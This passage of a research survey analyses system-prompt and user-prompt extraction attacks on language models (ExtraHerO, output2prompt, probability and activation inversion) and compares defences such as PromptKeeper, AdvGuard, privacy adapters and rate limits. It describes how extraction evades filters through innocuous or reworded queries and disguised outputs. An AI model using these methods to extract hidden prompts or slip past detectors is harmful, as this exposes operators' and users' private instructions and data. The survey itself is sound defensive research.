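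Their attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the parts that long system prompts usually have, such as a role, tool descriptions and safety rules. It works through these parts one at a time. After each reply, one language model updates the reconstruction and lists what is still missing, and another uses that list to write the next question. A third component tracks how many new words each round adds. It ends the search when few new words appear and the lists stay similar from round to round. If the lists stay similar but many new words keep appearing, it treats the additions as fabricated and starts again.

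The researchers tested it on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. All of these prompts were known, unlike most of those in *Just Ask*, so the researchers could score the results directly. One measure is the share of the original's key terms, such as tool names and rules, that appear in the reconstruction.

| Attack on the chatbot | BLEU | Sentence similarity | Key terms recovered |
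|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.3 | 49.8 | 16.5% |
| Another fixed approach | 11.3 | 60.9 | 20.0% |
| Output2prompt | 0.2 | 41.0 | 0.3% |
| ExtraHerO | 5.0 | 75.1 | 30.9% |

The fixed requests have higher BLEU scores because they sometimes obtained large parts of the original wording, though they often obtained nothing. ExtraHerO found the content more reliably but rephrased it. Output2prompt's BLEU of 0.2 is far below the 6.4 it reached on real GPT Store prompts in its original test, so the longer prompts or its setup here may have put it at a particular disadvantage.

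Recall of key terms is also flawed because it doesn't penalize additions. In a published example about a warehouse bot, ExtraHerO recovered all the key terms, including the three tools and the rule for reordering stock. Its reconstruction still scored 100% even though it added instructions to consider supplier reliability, regulatory compliance and several other things that aren't in the original.

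To test agents, the researchers placed their questions on web pages, and the agents read them from the screen and typed their answers. Across six agents for phones, browsers and desktop computers, ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms. Most of the other attacks recovered none, yet their sentence similarity was usually between 50 and 75. An attack can therefore score in that range without recovering anything specific about the prompt.

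Much of ExtraHerO's advantage comes from learning from replies. In an ablation, asking follow-up questions based on what was missing raised the key-term score from 1.0 to 17.1, and adding the other two components raised it to 21.5.

The method doesn't solve the problem of checking a reconstruction when the true prompt is unknown. It stops when new questions no longer produce new words, which can happen just as easily when the reconstruction is wrong. Li and colleagues also measure whether a model given the recovered prompt behaves like the original. That comparison could help because an attacker could make it on new questions without knowing the true prompt, though only against the service's visible behavior.

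### Weighing the three approaches

| | Ordinary questions | Requests for the prompt | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the hidden prompt | 4 for output2prompt | From one message to dozens | About 32,000 to several million |
| What the operator could notice | Little that is unusual | Messages about the model's instructions | A flood of nearly identical requests with changing settings |
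| Preparation | Training an inverse model | None, or a language model to write the questions | Training an inverse model, usually on a copy of the target |
| Result on system prompts | The app's purpose, little wording | From a refusal to the exact text | Somewhat more wording than ordinary questions |

Asking for a chatbot's system prompt is the obvious first choice for most people who want it. Asking takes little effort, needs no special access, and is the only one of the three methods that regularly produces long passages of the original. But it is also easy to recognize, and the attacker may get nothing if the model refuses. Ordinary questions suit an attacker who needs to avoid notice or whose target service accepts only certain inputs. The attack on probabilities is hard to justify for an outsider. At ten queries per second, half a million queries would take about 14 hours and 4.3 million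 would take five days, and the recovered system prompt may still be mostly a paraphrase.

### Why one reply rules out both methods

An adversary who has only one finished reply can't use either approach. A request for the instructions has to reach the model while the hidden prompt is in place, and someone reading a forwarded email has no access to that conversation. The binary search has to rerun the hidden prompt for every query, which the reader can't do even with the model's weights.

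The final client in distributed inference is an exception for probabilities if its machine also picks the tokens. To pick each token, it must compute the full list of probabilities, so a 64-token reply gives it the 64 lists that PILS needs. The client sends no queries, and nobody else can see that it kept the lists. Ye and colleagues would count this as a single output, N = 1, although it contains about two million probabilities. The client still can't question the model about its prompt unless it interferes with the conversation.

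PILS suits a machine that runs only the final layer and so can't match the prompt's tokens from left to right. That machine can feed its hidden states to an inverse model, which should recover about half of short instructions to Llama 2 exactly. A machine that holds several layers can do better with the activations it receives.

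## Which defences work in which setting

The available defences depend on what the defender still controls. When an attacker has only one finished reply, any protection has to come from the reply, the model or the pipeline. A chatbot's operator can also count, filter or refuse queries.

### Changing the reply

Raising the temperature is the easiest defence to apply, and more random replies should be harder to invert. Ye and colleagues found that it does little against Inv²A, their attack on single replies. The attack's BLEU score was 35.4 at a temperature of 0.5, 34.8 at 1 and 30.1 at 2. Output2prompt, given the same single replies, lost about five points over the same range. Higher temperatures would reduce the attacker's score further, but they would also make the replies drastically different from normal ones.

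Raising the temperature as a defence can help an attacker who collects many replies. Output2prompt did much better with 64 resampled replies at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1, probably because comparing varied replies reveals more about the prompt.

Ye and colleagues also replaced words in the replies with synonyms, as a person or program might do before passing a text on. Inv²A stayed ahead of output2prompt however many words they replaced, probably because changing "trip" to "journey" leaves the topic, names and numbers in place. Someone editing a reply before forwarding it would do better to delete the details that point to the request.

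The third defence from Ye and colleagues adds random noise to the model's first layer. This hindered the attack more than a higher temperature did, but it also made the model's normal replies worse, lowering their BLEU score by about 8% even at the best compromise they found. An attacker who knew about the noise could also train on noisy replies, which might restore some of the attack's effectiveness. Ye and colleagues call their work on defences preliminary.

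### Why a useful reply always reveals something

No defence of this kind can be perfect. If a reply y revealed nothing at all about the hidden prompt x, then

P(y | x) = P(y) for every prompt x

If a model's replies revealed nothing about its prompt, the model would be equally likely to write a given reply whatever the prompt was, so a request for a poem and a request for a tax calculation would get the same kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues argue similarly that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is to withhold it from the model, which defeats its purpose.

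The argument covers only the parts of a prompt that affect the reply, so a detail that the model ignores can stay private.

The length of a reply also limits how much it can reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A reply of 100 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary could carry up to about 1,500 bits, though ordinary text carries far less. A service that picks from 16 fixed answers leaks at most four bits per reply. This limit holds whatever method the attacker uses, but few services could work under such a restriction.

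### Adding noise between machines

In a distributed pipeline, the user's own machine runs the first layers, so it can alter the activations before sending them on. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* tests several ways to do this. Qu and colleagues' attack searches for a prompt that produces the observed activations. It still recovered 87.7% of the tokens when every participant added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the standard deviation to 1 lowered recovery to 79.5% and severely degraded the generated text.

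Storing each activation with only 8 bits of precision hardly affected the attack. Using 4 bits made recovery much harder but badly damaged the text the model generated. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers, would hide the activations properly but is far too slow for a large model. Qu and colleagues advise sharing a model only with trusted participants.

Another approach is to keep the text on the user's device. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that runs the first two and last two layers locally, so the cloud server never receives the tokens of the prompt or the reply. But the server still receives intermediate activations, and the paper confirms that a small network can learn to recover tokens from them.

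*SpliTEE* (2026) combines noise with trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Some of the heavy arithmetic runs outside it, and the paper tests whether an attacker can rebuild prompts from the inputs to those steps. The attack recovered less from the inputs to the model's final matrix than from those to its first layer.

### Training activations to hide the prompt

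Random noise damages useful and private information alike. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, try to remove only the private information. In their setup, one user's device runs the model's first four layers, and one cloud server runs the rest and may try to recover the prompt.

They insert a small network called a privacy adapter after each layer on the device. It squeezes each token's vector into a few hundred numbers, then expands it to its original size. A simulated attacker, q, learns to predict each token xⱼ from the vector Aⱼ that the device sends. The adapters, G, train against it, with the objective

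min over G, max over q: λ · E[Σⱼ log q(xⱼ | Aⱼ)] + (1 − λ) · L

The first term is high when the attacker predicts the prompt well. L is the model's error in predicting the next token, so the second term is high when the defence damages the model. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of privacy relative to quality. Training updates the attacker three times for every update to the adapters.

The adapter's output replaces the original vector. Noorbakhsh and colleagues first show why adding a learned change to the vector doesn't work. If the change is small and follows a fixed rule, different vectors usually stay different, so the information is still there. These adapters cut the simulated attacker's accuracy to about 50%, but an attacker trained from scratch recovered more than 85% of the tokens. Any defence trained against one attacker therefore needs testing against a newly trained one.

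The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the share of tokens that Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier recovered, reading one vector at a time, followed by the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The adapters compress each vector to 256 numbers, and λ is 0.5.

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
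| None | 88.4%, 32.9 | 85.1%, 17.3 | 94.7%, 10.0 |
| Mild Laplace noise | 64.9%, 75.2 | 61.1%, 31.5 | 85.8%, 17.4 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 17.2%, 2,537 | 26.7%, 4,222 | 56.2%, 903 |
| Privacy adapters | 63.4%, 90.1 | 53.7%, 60.1 | 53.8%, 11.9 |

The paper's own comparison lists about 51% for the adapters in all three columns. Those figures match the results for the simulated attacker used in training, while the paper's main results list the higher figures above for the classifier. Using the higher figures, the adapters are clearly better than noise only on legal cases. On airline reviews, mild noise protects almost as well and damages the model less. On medical notes, the adapters hide more than mild noise but result in nearly twice the perplexity.

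Compressing the vectors isn't enough by itself. At 8 bits each, 256 numbers can carry 2,048 bits, and identifying one token out of 32,000 takes only about 15. With λ at 0.1, the classifier still recovered 91.5% of the tokens in airline reviews, so most of the protection must come from the training against an attacker. The paper also derives an upper limit on the success of any attack, but the formula holds only if every sequence of tokens is equally likely, and real prompts are much easier to guess.

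In one example, an attack recovered the airline's name, Air Austral, but turned the route "RUN-SEY" into "LAX-G and". Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that the adapters protect specific words like these more than common ones. With λ at 0.9, recovery was 54–58% for specific words and 88–99% for common ones. Overall accuracy should lie between these ranges, but every overall score for Llama 2 7B at that setting is below 50%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

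The adapters add 5.6–8.4% to the response time, while some cryptographic methods take 14 minutes per token. The adapters don't protect the reply, so if the last machine picks the tokens, its owner can still run a text-only attack such as Inv²A.

### Splitting the prompt across machines

In *Hidden No More*, Pal and colleagues propose Cascade, which splits the prompt by position, so a participant might receive some tokens' vectors but not their neighbors'.

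Withholding some of the vectors disrupts attacks that match tokens from left to right, because checking a vector requires knowing all the tokens before it. An attacker whose machine receives only every fourth vector would have to guess four tokens at once, and a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10¹⁸ combinations of four. A language model could rule out most of them, but the search would still be much harder than trying 32,000 candidates for one token.

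Pal and colleagues report that Cascade resists their own matching attack and earlier methods, while the matching attack still works against defences that add noise or shuffle the activations. Cascade depends on the machines keeping their shares apart, since colluding machines could pool their vectors. Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier doesn't need the earlier tokens, so a machine might still use it to identify the tokens at its own positions, though not the rest of the prompt.

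### Testing replies for leakage

The simplest check a service can run on its replies is to block any that repeat part of the system prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that looked for any five-word run from the prompt. The filter stopped nearly all attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters. Attackers still extracted 35.2% of prompts on average from a model with 33 billion, and most prompts, at least approximately, from one with 70 billion. More capable models are better at following an instruction to disguise the prompt, for example by translating it.

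PromptKeeper, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a statistical test instead. It calculates the average log-likelihood of the reply's tokens, given the system prompt p and the user's query q:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the reply's tokens. In advance, the service works out how M is distributed for replies written with the system prompt and for replies written without it. For each new reply, it divides the probability density of M under the first distribution by its density under the second. If the ratio is low, the reply looks like one written without the prompt, and PromptKeeper lets it through. Otherwise, the model writes a new reply using a generic dummy prompt of similar length.

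Simply refusing would reveal information about the hidden prompt. Suppose the prompt limits emails to 100 words. An attacker can tell the model to repeat "I draft at most 50 words", then try 60, 70 and so on. If the service refuses only when the number is close to 100, the attacker learns the limit. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the version that refused revealed the limit this way, while the version with the dummy prompt repeated every sentence.

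The table below compares PromptKeeper with simpler defences on real GPT Store prompts. The scores are cosine similarities between the recovered and original prompts. The last row shows the attack's score when there is no system prompt to find.

| Defence | Direct requests, Llama 3.1 | Output2prompt, Llama 3.1 | Output2prompt, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 89.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
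| Telling the model not to reveal its prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Replacing replies that resemble the prompt | 78.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| No system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

PromptKeeper removed essentially all of the attacker's gain from direct requests for the prompt. Against output2prompt, which rebuilds the prompt from ordinary replies, it removed about three-quarters of the gain on Llama and a little under 60% on Mistral.

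Jiang and colleagues set PromptKeeper's test to wrongly pass at most 5% of leaking replies as safe. Their sample of leaking replies was made up of replies to real-world queries with the system prompt in place. Taken literally, the test would then replace about 95% of normal replies, and the service would hardly ever use its own prompt. But GPT-4 rated the replies as still following the prompt well. It would help to know what share of normal replies PromptKeeper replaced.

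PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the reply. A company that runs its own model has these probabilities, but a developer who builds on a closed API often doesn't. PromptKeeper can't protect a user prompt either, because replacing the user's request with a dummy would leave the model with nothing to answer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes another defence, a "soft" system prompt. The developer replaces the written prompt with optimized vectors that have the same effect on the model but can't be read as text. This should protect the exact wording, but someone could still describe the service's behaviour and write a new prompt that imitates it.

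### Do ordinary questions get past filters?

Zhang and colleagues argue that output2prompt evades filters because its queries look like those of any other user. The results above support this for the filter that rewrites suspicious queries, which barely changed the attack's cosine score on either model. PromptKeeper reduced the score by changing the replies, so the results don't support a broader claim that no defence works.

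A newer detector looks at how queries relate to each other. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which checks queries in three stages:

1. A classifier gives each query a risk score and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided that they are similar enough. Attackers who keep rewording the same request create large groups of linked queries.
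3. Once a group has at least 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high. If so, a small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the rest of the session.

In tests where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91.1–100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Against an attack carried out by a trained agent, AdvGuard caught at least 94%, while two existing filters caught about 35% and 71%. Two adaptive attacks recovered 73–95% of system prompts exactly without a defence but at most 1% with AdvGuard, and PromptKeeper did about as well.

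A false-positive rate of 3.4% could still be a problem for a busy service. If one query in a thousand is an attack, a million queries would include 1,000 attacks and produce about 34,000 false alarms, so around 97% of the flagged queries would be harmless. Several of the tests had false-positive rates close to zero, so the result depends heavily on what customers normally ask.

The attacks in these tests try to make the model disclose its instructions. The tests didn't include output2prompt, which sends only four queries and would finish long before a group reached 30, so only the first stage could catch it. But a request such as "Give me 16 scenarios where I can use you" contains none of the usual signs of extraction. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

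An operator could watch for the four published questions. They are more conspicuous than Zhang and colleagues suggest, since few customers would ask a bank's chatbot to compare itself with ChatGPT in exactly 16 sentences. But an attacker can easily reword them.

*The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) announces a detector for this earlier kind of probing, such as questions about what an assistant can do and what it refuses to do. Akamai sells the detector and employs Meiri. New customers ask the same questions, so a useful detector would have to tell them apart from attackers.

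### What rate limits can still do

Suppose a service allows 100 messages a day. Rebuilding Llama 2's next-token probabilities by binary search takes about 512,000 queries, or 14 years. The more efficient method takes 32,000 queries, which is still most of a year. Finding a rule that only one in a hundred ordinary questions triggers might take 300 queries, or three days. Output2prompt needs only four queries, so it could finish within a day.

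A rate limit strict enough to stop output2prompt would make a chatbot useless. Limiting the length of replies would help a little. If the service gave one list item per message instead of 16, the attacker would need 64 messages, which they could still send within a day. They might not need all 64, since Zhang and colleagues' user-prompt attack reached a high cosine similarity with only two outputs.

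### Designing for a prompt that leaks

Since none of these defences is reliable, the safest course is to write the system prompt as if users will read it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords, access keys and database details don't belong in the prompt.

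OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who learns the limit may be able to get the model to ignore it if the model enforces it, but gains very little if the bank's payment software does. OWASP adds that people can work out many of a chatbot's rules just by using it, even if they never see the exact wording.

OWASP broadened this category to "Hidden Context Exposure" in the third edition of its list, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates to August 4, 2026. According to Meiri, the category now also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents, user roles and other material that software places in the model's context. Such exposure matters more as models gain access to company systems, because an attacker can use a list of an assistant's tools to choose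 targets.

Some developers publish their system prompts. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, reported that in August 2024 Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts for its Claude apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* page still lists them, with dated updates. xAI has also published Grok's. Publishing a prompt leaves attackers nothing to steal and lets outsiders check it without an attack.

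Publishing a prompt is easier for a company whose main product is the model. A small developer may have little to sell except a well-written prompt, so a leak is a commercial loss even if the prompt contains no passwords. The defences above can slow copying, but moving the valuable part elsewhere, such as into a private database or software that the model calls, would protect it for longer.

### Why this doesn't help with private user prompts

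A developer can move a password out of the system prompt because the model doesn't need it to answer customers. Users often can't leave out their private information, because it is what the request is about. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together has to name them, and a useful reply will reflect both. A developer can also avoid the problem by publishing the system prompt, but publishing a user's prompt would expose the information the user wants to keep private.

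Users can still remove details that the task doesn't require. A manager who wants help with a warning letter can write "the employee" and add the name afterwards. The name then never reaches the model, so neither the reply nor the activations can reveal it. When the task requires sensitive details, users can run a model on their own computer or limit access to the pipeline to people they trust. They can also decide who sees the reply.

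### Defences compared

| Defence | Reader of one reply | User who questions a service | Machine in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Slight protection | Can help an attacker who resamples | None for the prompt's activations |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Little protection | Little expected, but untested | None |
| Noise in the model's first layer | Some protection, with about 8% lower BLEU in normal use | Untested | Untested at this strength |
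| Noise between machines | Not designed for this | Not applicable | Weak, unless it ruins the text |
| Privacy adapters | Not designed for this | Not applicable | Partial, with over half the tokens still recovered at λ = 0.5 |
| Cascade | None | Not applicable | Strong against matching attacks if the machines don't collude |
| Query filters and AdvGuard | Impossible, as there are no queries | AdvGuard is strong against requests for the prompt but untested on output2prompt | None |
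| PromptKeeper | Can't protect a user prompt | Strong against direct requests, partial against output2prompt | None |
| Rate limits | Impossible, as there are no queries | Stop attacks that need thousands of queries | None |
| Leaving secrets out of the prompt | Complete for details the task doesn't need | Complete for passwords and keys | Complete for details the task doesn't need |
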